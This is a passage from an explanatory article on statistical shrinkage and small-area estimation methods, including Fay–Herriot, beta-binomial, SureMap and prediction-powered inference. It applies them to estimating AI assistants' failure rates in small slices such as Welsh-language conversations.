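The county effect vᵢ is how much plots in county i tend to differ from the regression's prediction based on satellite readings, and eᵢⱼ is the variation between plots. To estimate a county's average, the analyst puts the average satellite reading for the whole county into the regression and adds the estimated county effect. The model shrinks that effect toward zero using the same kind of weight as before, σ²/(σ² + σₑ²/nᵢ), where σₑ² is the variance of eᵢⱼ and nᵢ is the number of plots.

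An AI evaluator could do the same with conversations. The length and topic of every Welsh conversation are known, even if only 20 are labeled. If those 20 include too many long conversations, the model can adjust for that.

The basic unit-level model ignores selection probabilities, which is a problem if the evaluator has oversampled suspicious conversations. Rao and Rao note that its estimates may then not approach the truth even as a slice gains more labels. The Fay–Herriot model avoids this by starting from a direct estimate that already includes the sampling weights, and You and Rao proposed a weighted unit-level model in 2002. In simulations that Rao and Rao cite, the weighted unit-level model was clearly more accurate than a Fay–Herriot model based on simple weighted averages. The two were almost equally accurate when the Fay–Herriot model's direct estimates also used the case-level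 information.

*Multilevel regression with poststratification*, which Gelman and Little introduced in 1997, also models individual cases. The analyst divides the population into cells, such as combinations of age, sex and region, and fits a hierarchical model that predicts the outcome in each cell. The prediction for a cell with few respondents draws on data from cells that share its age group or region. Poststratification then averages the cell predictions, weighting each by the cell's share of the population.

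Suppose the model estimates that the assistant fails on 4% of short Welsh questions and 20% of long Welsh documents, and that 80% of Welsh traffic consists of short questions. The poststratified failure rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. If half the labels came from long documents, the raw failure rate in the labeled sample would be around 12%.

Pollsters use the method to produce estimates for small areas and to correct unrepresentative samples. One study of the 2012 US presidential election polled users of the Xbox games console. Although 93% of the respondents were male, the adjusted estimates agreed with those from conventional polls. YouGov used the method to correctly predict the winner in 93% of constituencies in the 2017 British election. But poststratification corrects only for differences in the variables that define the cells. If graders mostly see conversations that led to complaints,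 the estimated failure rate will be too high within every cell, and reweighting the cells won't fix it.

### When a slice shows no failures

The Welsh calculation used the 5% rate to work out d. The textbook formula for a standard error uses the slice's own observed rate instead. If 20 labels show no failures, that makes d zero, the same flaw that makes the normal approximation fail. Then γ = 1, and the model doesn't shrink the estimate of 0% at all.

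With three failures, the same formula gives a variance of 0.0064 and an estimate of 5.6%, so the model shrinks high estimates too much and doesn't shrink the lowest ones at all. If the true failure rate for a language is 5%, its estimates will average only 3.3%, even when the evaluator knows the typical rate and σ² exactly.

Kawano and colleagues point out that the normal approximation is weakest in the smallest slices, where estimates also rely most on data from other slices. Rao notes a related problem, which is that with small samples the sampling variance may depend on the quantity being estimated. This is always true of a failure rate θ, because the sampling variance of the rate observed in n cases is θ(1 − θ)/n.

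Official statisticians have repeatedly found that some small areas lack a usable variance estimate. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (2025) fits a Fay–Herriot model to 300 small administrative areas, and in 12 of them the variance estimate was missing, zero or close to zero. The analysts gave each of the 12 a "phantom" group of imaginary respondents with the same prevalence as the larger surrounding region.

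Taking logarithms causes another problem, because zero has no logarithm. Slud and Maiti (2005), in *Small-Area Estimation based on Survey Data from a Left-Censored Fay-Herriot Model*, describe a Census Bureau model that used the logarithm of the number of poor children in each county's sample and discarded counties with none. They proposed estimates that account for the discarded counties. In an evaluation of rare failures, discarding zeros would inflate the estimated failure rate. If a model failed 5% of the time in every language and each language had 20 labels, dropping the languages with no failures would raise the average rate to 7.8%.

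The simplest remedy is to *smooth* the variances by predicting each slice's variance from its sample size and a more stable failure rate, as the Welsh calculation did with 5%. *Design-based composite estimation of small proportions in small domains* (2022) uses this approach but notes that the reported errors still tend to be too small because they ignore uncertainty in the variances. *A spatial variance-smoothing area level model for small area estimation* (2022) instead models the direct estimates and their variances together, and *Mapping Subnational Vulnerability to Inadequate Micronutrient Intake* (2026) applies that kind of model to diets.

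When data are sparser still, analysts model the counts directly, as *A Computationally Efficient Approach to Fully Bayesian Benchmarking* (2022) recommends. In a *beta-binomial model*, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the slices' true failure rates follow a beta distribution, which takes values only between 0 and 1. A beta distribution with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points has the parameters a = 5.89 and b = 111.86. They work like 5.89 failures and 111.86 passes that the evaluator had already seen. Adding 3 failures and 17 passes gives

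(5.89 + 3) / (5.89 + 111.86 + 20) = 8.89 / 137.75 = 6.5%

| Failures in 20 labels | Fay–Herriot, slice's own variance | Fay–Herriot, smoothed variance | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.4% | 6.5% |

With a smoothed variance, the Fay–Herriot estimates are almost identical to the beta-binomial ones. This is consistent with *Differential Privacy Guarantees in Small Area Estimation* (2026), which notes that statisticians have often applied the Fay–Herriot model successfully to yes-or-no outcomes. The models differ more in their reported uncertainty. After three failures, the standard deviation for the Welsh rate is 1.9 points under Fay–Herriot and 2.1 under the beta-binomial model, which accounts for higher rates being harder to estimate precisely.

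A *logistic hierarchical model* also works with counts but puts the regression on the log-odds of failure, log(θ/(1 − θ)). This keeps every predicted rate between 0 and 1 and makes it easy to include facts about slices or individual cases. The estimates have no simple formula like the one above, so software has to compute them numerically.

### When there are few slices

So far we have assumed that the typical rate and σ² are known. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate them from the slices and then treat the estimates as if they were the true values. This works well with hundreds of slices, but σ² is hard to estimate from a few. With ten languages, 20 labels each and true rates that vary across languages with a standard deviation of 2 points, sampling error accounts for most of the scatter in the direct estimates. Under the normal model, the simplest estimate of σ² (the observed variance minus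 the sampling variance) would be zero or negative about 43% of the time, and still about 15% of the time with 100 languages.

If σ² is estimated as zero, γ is zero everywhere, so every slice gets the regression prediction whatever its own labels show. The estimated error, γd, is then also zero. This happens in a famous example of hierarchical modeling, a study of test coaching in eight schools. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) notes that this example has the same form as a Fay–Herriot model. The estimated benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors of 9 to 18. Fay and Herriot's method estimates σ² as zero, which would give all eight schools the same benefit of about 8 points. But the data are also compatible with large differences between schools.

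Rao and Rao describe two partial fixes within empirical Bayes. *Adjusted maximum likelihood* always gives an estimate of σ² above zero. Prasad and Rao's formula for the mean squared error adds terms for the uncertainty in β and σ². These terms shrink in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of slices.

*Full Bayesian* fitting also places a prior distribution on β and σ², and averages the results over their plausible values. Suppose that, given the data, the standard deviation between languages is equally likely to be 1 point or 5 points. The Welsh estimate is 5.4% with the first value and 10.1% with the second. The full Bayesian estimate is their average, 7.8%, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which includes the difference between the two estimates. Empirical Bayes with a single value of 2 points would give 6.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

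The drawback is that someone has to choose the prior for σ², and with few slices the choice can affect the answer. Even a moderate number of slices can leave σ² uncertain. For Efron and Morris's 36 cities, the plausible values ranged from 0.004 to 0.037, a factor of nine. Their method still beat the separate estimates across that whole range, so an evaluator who is unsure how much to shrink still has good reason to shrink.

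### Official poverty estimates

The US Census Bureau's Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates program has produced poverty estimates for states and counties since March 1997, when it released its first figures, for 1993. The state model combined direct estimates from a national household survey with a regression on the previous census and other records. *The Two Cultures of Prevalence Mapping* (2021) describes the county estimates as an application of the Fay–Herriot model.

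The state model had trouble estimating σ² from few areas. William Bell of the Census Bureau reported in 1999 that, for several years of data on school-age children, the maximum likelihood estimate of σ² was exactly zero. Using that estimate would have given no weight to any state's own survey data, even California's, which had one of the largest samples. Bell addressed this with a full Bayesian model, which gives some weight to each state's own data.

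The World Bank's long-standing method for mapping poverty fits a model of household income to a survey and uses it to simulate incomes for every household in the census. Rao and Rao explain that averaging many simulations cancels each district's departure from the regression, so even a surveyed district's estimate comes almost entirely from the regression. A modified version keeps the estimated departure for each surveyed district, and in a simulation study by Diallo and Rao it was much more accurate for those districts. The World Bank has since added methods of this kind to its software.

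## Shrinkage applied to AI systems: methods and measured gains

AI researchers can often check how far off a shrunken estimate is. They take a dataset with tens of thousands of graded cases, compute each slice's rate from all its cases, and treat the result as the truth. They then draw a small sample, estimate every slice's rate from it, and repeat this many times to find which method comes closest on average. Official statisticians can rarely check their estimates because they don't know the true values, such as the poverty rate of a small county.

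The main tests of this kind date from 2021 to 2024 and used AI systems that are now old. They also leave out slices that are rare even in the full dataset, because measuring a slice's true rate takes a fair number of cases. Khodak and colleagues, for example, skipped groups with fewer than 40 cases in the full data. The measured gains are therefore for slices with few labels in the sample but more in the full dataset. Slices that are rare in both may resemble the common ones less than the tested slices do.

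### Using scores instead of counting failures

A hospital's risk model scores each patient, and the hospital offers extra care to everyone above a threshold. Suppose only two patients in a slice later returned to hospital, and both had scored just above the threshold. The model missed neither, so the direct estimate of the false negative rate is zero. But because both scores were so close to the threshold, we would expect the model to miss many similar patients.

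In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) used this extra information by fitting a regression, hierarchical in some versions, to the scores themselves. The regression predicts how scores are distributed for patients with a given outcome, demographic group and medical history. The evaluator can then estimate the share of returning patients whose scores would fall below the threshold, even in a slice where few patients returned.

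Scores can make failure-rate estimates much more precise, even before any borrowing from other slices. If the scores follow a bell curve of known width and the failure rate is 10%, ten scores estimate that rate about as precisely as 29 pass-or-fail labels. However, the calculation relies on the tail of the curve having the right shape, and a small slice has almost no cases in the tail to check this.

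Miller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated population of five million people with a heart-disease score, and on 96,229 hospital admissions from the diabetes data. In each of six versions of the simulation, at least one of their regressions was more accurate than the direct estimates, and the gains were largest in the smallest groups. But an evaluator has to choose a regression without knowing the true values, and a bad choice can make the estimates worse. When scores depended on combinations of attributes, a regression that only added up the effects of single attributes had a much larger error than the direct estimates on one common measure, the chance that a high-risk person scores above a low-risk one.

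Miller and colleagues guard against this by setting some scores aside and checking how well the regression predicts them. If a simple curve fitted to the slice's own scores predicts them better, the evaluator should change the regression or go back to the direct estimate. This check exposed the bad regression in the simulation, but it would be much less reliable in a slice with six records.

Many AI evaluations have no such scores. A grader may mark a chatbot's answer only as right or wrong, so later methods mostly model the failure rate itself.

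### A regression that includes the direct estimates

The *structured regression* of Herlihy and colleagues predicts each group's rate from facts about the group. In the diabetes data these are its sex, age band and ethnicity, plus seven averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays. The regression also has a separate coefficient for each of the 32 groups, so it can match any set of direct estimates exactly. A penalty keeps it from doing so:

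minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − xᵢ′β)²/dᵢ + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

As in the Fay–Herriot model, yᵢ is the direct estimate for group i, dᵢ its variance and xᵢ the facts about the group. Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty, so the regression returns the direct estimates, while a very large λ gives every group the same value. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by *cross-validation*. They fit the regression on nine-tenths of the data, check its predictions on the remaining tenth, and repeat until each tenth has been held out once.

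This kind of penalized regression is called a *lasso*, and it shrinks estimates differently from Fay–Herriot. If the other coefficients stay fixed, it moves a group's estimate toward the value predicted from its attributes by λdᵢ/2, and stops if it gets there. If λdᵢ/2 is 2 percentage points for a group with 100 labels, it is 10 points for a group with 20. If the smaller group's direct estimate is 15 points above the prediction, its final estimate is 5 points above it. If the direct estimate is only 8 points above, the final estimate equals the prediction. Fay–Herriot would keep a fraction of the gap in both cases.

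In the main test, Herlihy and colleagues drew 20 samples of 5,000 from the 73,988 admissions and estimated six measures for each group, including accuracy and the false negative rate. Structured regression had a much lower average error than the direct estimates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower, and their coverage stayed close to the stated level. An evaluator would need about 56% more labels to narrow a direct interval by 20%.

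A James–Stein estimator and a simple empirical Bayes estimator did about as well as structured regression. Structured regression was slightly better in small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones. All three beat the score-based method of Miller and colleagues, whose intervals also missed the true values too often. Using shrinkage therefore seems to have mattered more here than the choice among these three formulas.

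Even after shrinkage, most groups' intervals for the false negative rate remained wide and overlapped, and statistical tests found no difference between groups. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to a lack of data and warn against reading it as evidence that the groups fare equally well.

Herlihy and colleagues also applied the method to five commercial speech recognition systems, using 4,282 audio clips from 105 speakers. Clips of one speaker, like repeat admissions of one patient, aren't independent. When they averaged each speaker's clips first, the intervals became much wider and the regression pulled the group estimates more strongly toward the mean. An evaluator who treats every clip as independent will shrink the estimates too little.

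### Topics in language model benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, ran the largest test of shrinkage on language models, estimating a model's accuracy on each topic within a benchmark. Like Fay–Herriot, their estimator is a weighted average of the topic's observed accuracy and a regression prediction, but the regression uses boosted decision trees, a flexible machine learning method. Its inputs are the wording of the questions, the language model's confidence in its answers, and the model and task each result came from.

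The study tested four small language models, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-2b, on more than a dozen benchmarks with between 40 and just over 200 subgroups each, drawing 1,000 samples per benchmark. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the combined estimate's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than that of the regression alone. Intervals were 20% narrower on average, and most had at least 90% coverage against a target of 95%, though the coverage guarantee holds only on average across topics.

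In a separate test they gave every topic the same number of labels. The table shows the mean squared error as a multiple of the direct estimate's (the median across benchmarks), and roughly how many extra labels per topic would have reduced the direct estimate's error by as much as the combined estimate did:

| Labels per topic | Regression alone | Combined estimate | Equivalent extra labels |
|---|---|---|---|
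| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 4 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 8 |

These gains are real but modest. At ten labels, the combined estimate is about as accurate as a direct estimate from twelve.

One reason is that the regression captured little about the topics. When Fogliato and colleagues removed the wording of the questions and the task information, accuracy barely changed. The regression mostly predicted that a given language model would do about equally well on everything, so the method largely pulled each topic's estimate toward that model's average. Kawano and colleagues combine shrinkage with automated graders, which add another source of information.

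The way the variances are estimated may be another reason. Fogliato and colleagues appear to compute each topic's variance from its own observed accuracy, so a topic with a perfect score has an estimated variance of zero and the formula doesn't shrink it at all. Herlihy and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating one variance from all groups and dividing it by each group's size.

The combined estimate did worse than the direct one on questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, that required the model to write out an answer. Its mean squared error was 0.0016 against 0.0010, so a typical miss grew from 3.2 to 4.0 percentage points. Most topics had plenty of questions, which made the direct estimates accurate, while the regression was off by about 14 points. If the two errors were unrelated, a fixed weight of 95% on the direct estimate and 5% on the regression would have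 done slightly better than the direct estimate alone. But the method has to estimate its weights from the data, and here it probably gave the regression too much weight.

The mean squared error fell by about a fifth on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and by more than half on SQuAD2.0, a reading test.

### Slices that share attributes

Hispanic women over 80 have something in common with Hispanic men over 80, and something else in common with white women over 80. Khodak and colleagues designed SureMap to learn which of these similarities matter. With just sex and age, it treats a group's rate as a sum:

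θ(sex, age) = overall level + sex effect + age effect + the group's own effect

Each effect comes from a normal distribution with its own standard deviation. If rates vary a lot with age and hardly at all with sex, the estimate for women over 80 draws mainly on data from men over 80. With three attributes, the model also includes effects for each pair of attributes, which makes eight standard deviations to set.

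SureMap sets them with *Stein's unbiased risk estimate*, a formula from 1981 that estimates how large an estimator's error is without knowing the truth. It is easiest to see when every slice gets the same shrinkage weight γ. As in the James–Stein formula, let S be the sum of squared distances between m measurements and a guess fixed in advance, all in units of the standard error. The estimated total squared error is

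(1 − γ)² × S + 2γm − m

Suppose there are 50 slices and S is 100. The estimated error is 50 if the measurements are left unchanged (γ = 1) and also 50 if the guess replaces them all (γ = 0). It is lowest halfway between (γ = 0.5), at 25. James and Stein's formula gives nearly the same weight, 0.52. SureMap minimizes the same kind of estimate over all its standard deviations at once, so it doesn't have to set labels aside for tuning.

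This tuning weights each group's squared error by its number of labels, so large groups influence it most, but the largest gains came in small groups. Khodak and colleagues compared SureMap with direct estimates, a single average for everyone, a James–Stein estimator and structured regression. SureMap had the lowest error on the diabetes data and on a task where the language model Llama 3 70B guessed people's incomes from census records. On a speech recognition task, it did about as well as James–Stein. When there was extremely little speech data, the single average was best. On a measure with occasional very large errors, SureMap was still accurate, but no longer more accurate than the older methods. Most of SureMap's advantage came from the overall level and the single-attribute effects, and little came from combinations of attributes.

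### Pooling across customers of the same model

Many companies may use the same AI model, each with only a few labeled examples from each small group. SureMap combines their data by estimating a typical failure rate for each group across all the companies, then pulling each company's own estimate toward it. The companies need to share only their group averages and counts, not individual records.

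This kind of borrowing assumes instead that a group's failure rate is similar across companies using the same assistant. If thirty companies use the same customer-support assistant and each has 20 labeled Welsh examples, the method can work under this assumption even if the assistant does far worse in Welsh than in English.

Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. They treated the other 49 states and Puerto Rico as customers, with up to 54 groups in each, defined by race, sex and age. Using a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the average error of the direct estimates, an improvement that would otherwise take about four times as many labels. It did worse than the direct estimates in only two of the 50 places. A James–Stein method that also borrowed information across states usually reduced the error less, but it improved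 on the direct estimates in all 50 places, so a customer with no way to check the result might reasonably prefer it.

The gains were larger in a speech recognition test with 20 artificial customers, where SureMap cut the error for each customer by a factor of 2 to 3.5. But Khodak and colleagues created these customers by sorting recordings by topic and then giving each recording a 50% chance of being randomly reassigned, so the customers may resemble each other more than real ones would. SureMap remained more accurate than the other methods when the researchers varied the amount of mixing, and it needed data from only one additional customer to improve on the best method that used a single customer's data.

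As with any shrinkage toward a common value, the estimates tend to make groups look more alike than they are.

### Government frameworks

Since 2025, government institutes have recommended hierarchical models for testing advanced AI. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute that fits logistic hierarchical models to results with several levels, such as repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, and benchmarks within a domain like coding. They recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are becoming common because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

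Luettgau and colleagues' main example of estimating separate domains has far more data than that. It compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their 95% intervals are 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Ordinary 95% intervals would be practically the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, because with this many questions a hierarchical model adds almost nothing to the estimate for each domain. The paper says that conventional error bars are much narrower and may produce overconfidence, but the ones it shows extend only one standard error on each side.

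The example's settings would strongly affect the estimates if there were few questions. Under its prior, a standard deviation between domains much above 0.1 on the log-odds scale is implausible, yet coding and reasoning differ by about 1.8. With thousands of questions, the data override the prior. With 20 questions per domain, a standard deviation of 0.1 would give each domain's own results a weight of at most 5%, and the two estimates would be close together. Luettgau and colleagues advise checking what a prior implies before using it, and this check is necessary when evaluating small slices.

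Their rule for deciding that two results are equivalent is also risky for small slices. Two results count as equivalent when one interval lies entirely inside the other, which happens more easily when a slice has few labels and therefore a wide interval. Suppose an assistant's failure rate in English is between 9% and 11%, and three failures in 20 give an interval of 3% to 38% in Welsh. The two languages would count as equivalent under this rule, even though the Welsh data are also compatible with a failure rate three times as high.

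NIST published the US guidance, a report by Keller and colleagues, in February 2026. They applied similar statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, the statistical models gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions about the data. This result is for overall scores and doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for a small slice.

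The report is still useful for planning how to test a slice, because it separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, a set of models scored about 83% on each of two tasks. On word problems about tables, results for each question were fairly consistent, and more of the variation was between questions. On a logic task, results for the same question differed more often. Suppose a slice has ten questions and the evaluator asks each one five times. If the system always gets each question right or always gets it wrong, the 50 answers provide only as much information as ten labels. They provide as much as 50 labels if all the questions are equally hard and the answers vary at random.

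### How strong should the prior be?

Other recent work uses the beta-binomial model, in which the prior acts like a number of imaginary earlier results. An evaluator with few labels has to decide how many imaginary results the prior should count as.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) fits a hierarchical model across the tasks in a benchmark. Its main aim is to quantify uncertainty in the overall score, but the model also makes the estimates for tasks with few questions less noisy. In the paper's illustration, model B is truly better than model A on one task with 200 questions and equally good on two tasks with thousands. A standard interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while the hierarchical model's interval excludes it, correctly indicating that B is better.

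But that prior carries as much weight as about 4,000 imaginary answers per task, and it is centered on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so it favors B before any data are seen. It even puts B ahead on the two large tasks, where both models answered half the questions correctly. The example shows that a strong prior can narrow an interval, but it doesn't show that the data support the conclusion.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) got the best results with a much weaker prior in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*. They predicted how AI systems would do on a new benchmark from at most 31 labels, using a prior centered on the system's average on other benchmarks. They tried priors worth between half an observation and 32 observations on 79 combinations of system and benchmark. A prior worth two observations worked best, with an average squared prediction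 error of 0.200, compared with 0.209 for eight observations and 0.229 for 32.

The borrowed average itself did not reduce the error, which was 0.2003 with it and 0.1996 when every prediction started at 50%. This is weaker evidence against borrowing than it looks, because for 46 of the 79 combinations the method had no suitable record of the system and used a general average of about 51%, almost the same starting point.

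The best strength for a prior depends on how much the slices differ. Under a prior worth two observations and centered on 50%, every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which is sensible for unrelated benchmarks. In the earlier Welsh example, failure rates varied between languages by only 2 percentage points, and the matching prior, centered on 5%, was worth 118 observations. With three failures in 20, that prior gives an estimate of 6.5%, while a prior with the same center but worth only two observations gives 14.1%. Ergun and colleagues tested whole benchmarks, so their result doesn't show which of these priors an evaluator should use for languages within one assistant.

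*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) combines results across tasks to estimate reliability, such as the chance that a system solves the same task 60 times in a row. A system that solves a task 95% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing this. But it has a 60% chance of succeeding in all of ten attempts, and a simple estimate would then put the chance of 60 straight successes at 100%. The paper instead fits a distribution of success rates across all tasks, using a *beta mixture*, a weighted combination of up to four beta distributions. With ten attempts per task, this cut the average error for 60 straight successes from 12.0 to 4.9 percentage points. Simple estimates needed about 30 attempts per task to do as well. Direct methods are more accurate when the evaluator has at least as many attempts per task as the number of straight successes being estimated.

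These results are for whole benchmarks. Tironi and colleagues also used the model to estimate how much a system's accuracy varies with the wording of its instructions, and an evaluator could try using it to estimate how much accuracy varies across slices. For example, the fitted distribution might show that about a tenth of languages have failure rates above 20%, even when there are too few labels to identify which ones.

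## Adding automated graders to a few human labels

An automated grader is cheap enough to run on every case in a slice. Kawano and colleagues spent about six dollars to score 68,371 chatbot responses with gpt-5-nano, a small language model. But grading more cases doesn't remove a grader's systematic mistakes, so the evaluator uses a few human labels to measure and correct for those mistakes.

### Correcting the grader's average

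*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes this correction in two steps. The evaluator averages the automated grades over all N cases in the slice, then subtracts the grader's average error on the n cases that also have human labels:

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the automated grade and yⱼ is the human label. Both are 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The first sum is over all cases, and the second is over the labeled cases.

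Suppose the grader marks 125 of the month's 1,000 Welsh conversations as failures, or 12.5%. A Welsh speaker labels a random 20 and finds 3 failures. The grader marked 4 of those 20 as failures, including two of the three real ones and two answers that were fine. It therefore overstated the failure rate on this sample by 1 in 20, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12.5% − 5% = 7.5%.

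That is half the direct estimate of 15%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

15% + (12.5% − 20%) = 7.5%

The grader flagged 20% of the labeled conversations but 12.5% of all the Welsh ones. Bad conversations are therefore probably overrepresented in the labeled sample, so PPI lowers the estimate.

A poor grader can make this adjustment do more harm than good. *PPI++*, a tuned version, multiplies the adjustment by a number λ:

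θ̂ = direct estimate + λ × (average grade over all cases − average grade over labeled cases)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the grader, and setting it to 1 gives the original PPI. The best value is approximately the slope of a regression of the labels on the grades. If the true failure rate is 10%, and the grader flags 80% of failures and 5% of good answers, the best λ is 0.62. The Welsh estimate then becomes 10.4%.

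*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have had these formulas for decades. The PPI estimate of an average is identical to the *difference estimator* that Cassel and colleagues published in 1976, and PPI++ has the same form as the *generalized regression estimator*. The automated grade takes the place of facts such as age or region, which survey statisticians usually know for everyone in a population. The older literature also covers questions that AI evaluators face, such as how to divide labels among groups.

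With a random sample of labels, PPI is right on average however bad the grader is. This holds for a slice only if the correction comes from that slice's own labels. Mozer shows that when researchers compare two groups using one pooled correction, the estimated gap is off by however much the grader's average error differs between the groups. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias. If a grader understates the failure rate by 1 point in English and by 8 points in Welsh, a correction based mostly on English labels would leave the Welsh estimate about 7 points too low.

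### Why ten labels are still too few

When there are many more graded cases than labeled ones, the variance of PPI is roughly the variance of the grader's errors divided by n. A better grader makes the numerator smaller, but the variance still falls only in proportion to 1/n. Here are the standard errors for the grader just described, with ten labels and the best possible λ:

| Standard error with ten labels (percentage points) | True failure rate 10% | True failure rate 1% |
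|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 9.5 | 3.1 |
| PPI | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 7.0 | 3.0 |

At a failure rate of 10%, ten labels combined with the grader give an estimate about as precise as 19 labels alone would. At 1%, they match only about 11, because most of the answers the grader flags are fine. At that rate, untuned PPI is about as precise as a direct estimate from two labels, which is much worse than ignoring the grader and using all ten.

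Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this figure the *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. In their simulation, where grades and labels had a correlation of 0.9, 500 labels plus 1,000 automated grades had an effective sample size of about 1,100. With unlimited graded cases, ten labels would have an effective sample size of about 53 at a correlation of 0.9 and about 16 at a correlation of 0.6.

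Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, point out that PPI has an error of order 1/n even with the best possible predictor, unless the outcome is completely predictable from the case. With enough graded cases, the only error in the grader's uncorrected average is its bias, so this average can beat PPI if the grader's mistakes happen to cancel out across the slice.

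Small samples also make the uncertainty hard to measure. The grader in the table disagrees with the human on 6.5% of cases when the failure rate is 10%. With ten labels, there is a 51% chance of seeing no disagreement. If that happens, the estimated variance of the correction is zero, so the standard interval for the recorded cases has no width.

Martinon and colleagues recommend the standard intervals only for slices with at least 50 human labels. For smaller slices, they suggest a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the labeled cases to see how much the estimate varies. But if the grader and the human agree on all ten labeled cases, they will agree in every resample too, so the bootstrap will show no variation in how often they disagree.

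### Shrinking toward the grader's average

Li and Ignatiadis combine PPI++ with shrinkage. They pull each slice's corrected estimate toward the grader's uncorrected average for the same slice:

θ̂ᵢ = γᵢ × corrected estimate + (1 − γᵢ) × grader's average, where γᵢ = τ²/(τ² + dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the variance of the corrected estimate, and τ² is the typical squared difference between the grader's averages and the truth. Estimating τ² requires data from other slices, because no slice has enough labels to measure how accurate its own grader average is. Li and Ignatiadis choose τ² by minimizing an estimate of the total error, much as SureMap does. Their version also accounts for the use of the same automated grades in both parts of the formula.

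In the Welsh example, the corrected estimate is 10.4% with a standard error of about 4.9 points. If the grader's average is typically off by 3 points, γ is 9/(9 + 24) = 0.27. The final estimate is 0.27 × 10.4% + 0.73 × 12.5% = 11.9%.

They tested the method on Amazon reviews with two versions of BERT, an older language model, in place of a grader. The table shows mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000:

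| | Standard BERT | BERT tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Model's uncorrected average | 41.3 | 3.9 |
| PPI++ | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| PPI++ with shrinkage | 8.5 | 3.3 |

The uncorrected average was worst with one model and better than PPI++ with the other. The combined method was best with both. In theory, its average error across many slices should also be no larger than that of PPI++ or the uncorrected average. But even with the tuned model, the direct estimate was at least as close to the truth in about 19% of the slices.

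Using a single τ² for all slices is a strong assumption if the grader is much worse in some of them. Suppose the true Welsh failure rate is 20% but the grader flags only 5% of Welsh conversations, while in other languages the rate it flags is typically within 3 points of the true rate. With the same weight of 0.27 on the corrected estimate, the final Welsh estimate would average about 9%.

### Recalibrating the grader on other slices

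The evaluator can instead use other slices to improve the grades, and still correct them with the slice's own labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) takes this approach. Suppose the grader scores answers from 0 to 1. The method uses labels from all the other slices to fit a curve that converts each score into the average human label at that score, then applies PPI with the converted scores. If the curve fits the slice poorly, the interval gets wider, but the correction from the slice's own labels still removes the bias.

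They prove that only nonlinear recalibration can help. PPI++ already multiplies the grades by the best available number, λ, so stretching or shifting them beforehand makes no difference in large samples. Many AI evaluations use a pass-or-fail grader, which produces only two values, and a straight line can convert two values into any other two. Recalibrating such a grader therefore adds nothing once the evaluator knows the best λ.

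The paper's main application tests whether chatbots answer election questions differently when users mention their race or party. There were 72 comparisons, each with 186 pairs of answers. For 40 pairs in each comparison, five people rated how similar the two answers were in meaning, for a total of 14,400 ratings. With gpt-5-mini as the grader, shared recalibration gave the narrowest intervals. With more labels, a more cautious version that also learns from the slice's own labels gave intervals about as narrow.

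Narrow intervals are useful only if they contain the true value, and Emmenegger and colleagues couldn't check this because they didn't have human ratings for all 186 pairs. They ran a separate test with gpt-5-mini's scores in place of human ratings and gpt-4o-mini as the grader. Shared recalibration again did best. But the differences between two models from the same company may be more consistent than those between a model and a person, so the test may overstate how well the method works.

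The test also showed that when PPI++ chose λ from very few labels per slice, its intervals were too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and barely changed the error, because the recalibrated scores were already good. A fixed λ of 1 is risky with a poor grader, as the table of standard errors showed. Kawano and colleagues instead estimate a single λ from the labels in all slices together. A shared λ may be wrong for Welsh, but this mainly reduces precision, since the Welsh labels still correct the bias.

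### Prediction-powered smoothing

Kawano and colleagues use these corrected estimates in a Fay–Herriot model, a method they call *prediction-powered smoothing*. The automated grades make each slice's own estimate less noisy, and their average in the slice also goes into the regression that sets the value the estimate shrinks toward. A second version accounts for how slices nest in broader categories, so the estimate for one type of math problem draws more on other math problems than on logic puzzles.

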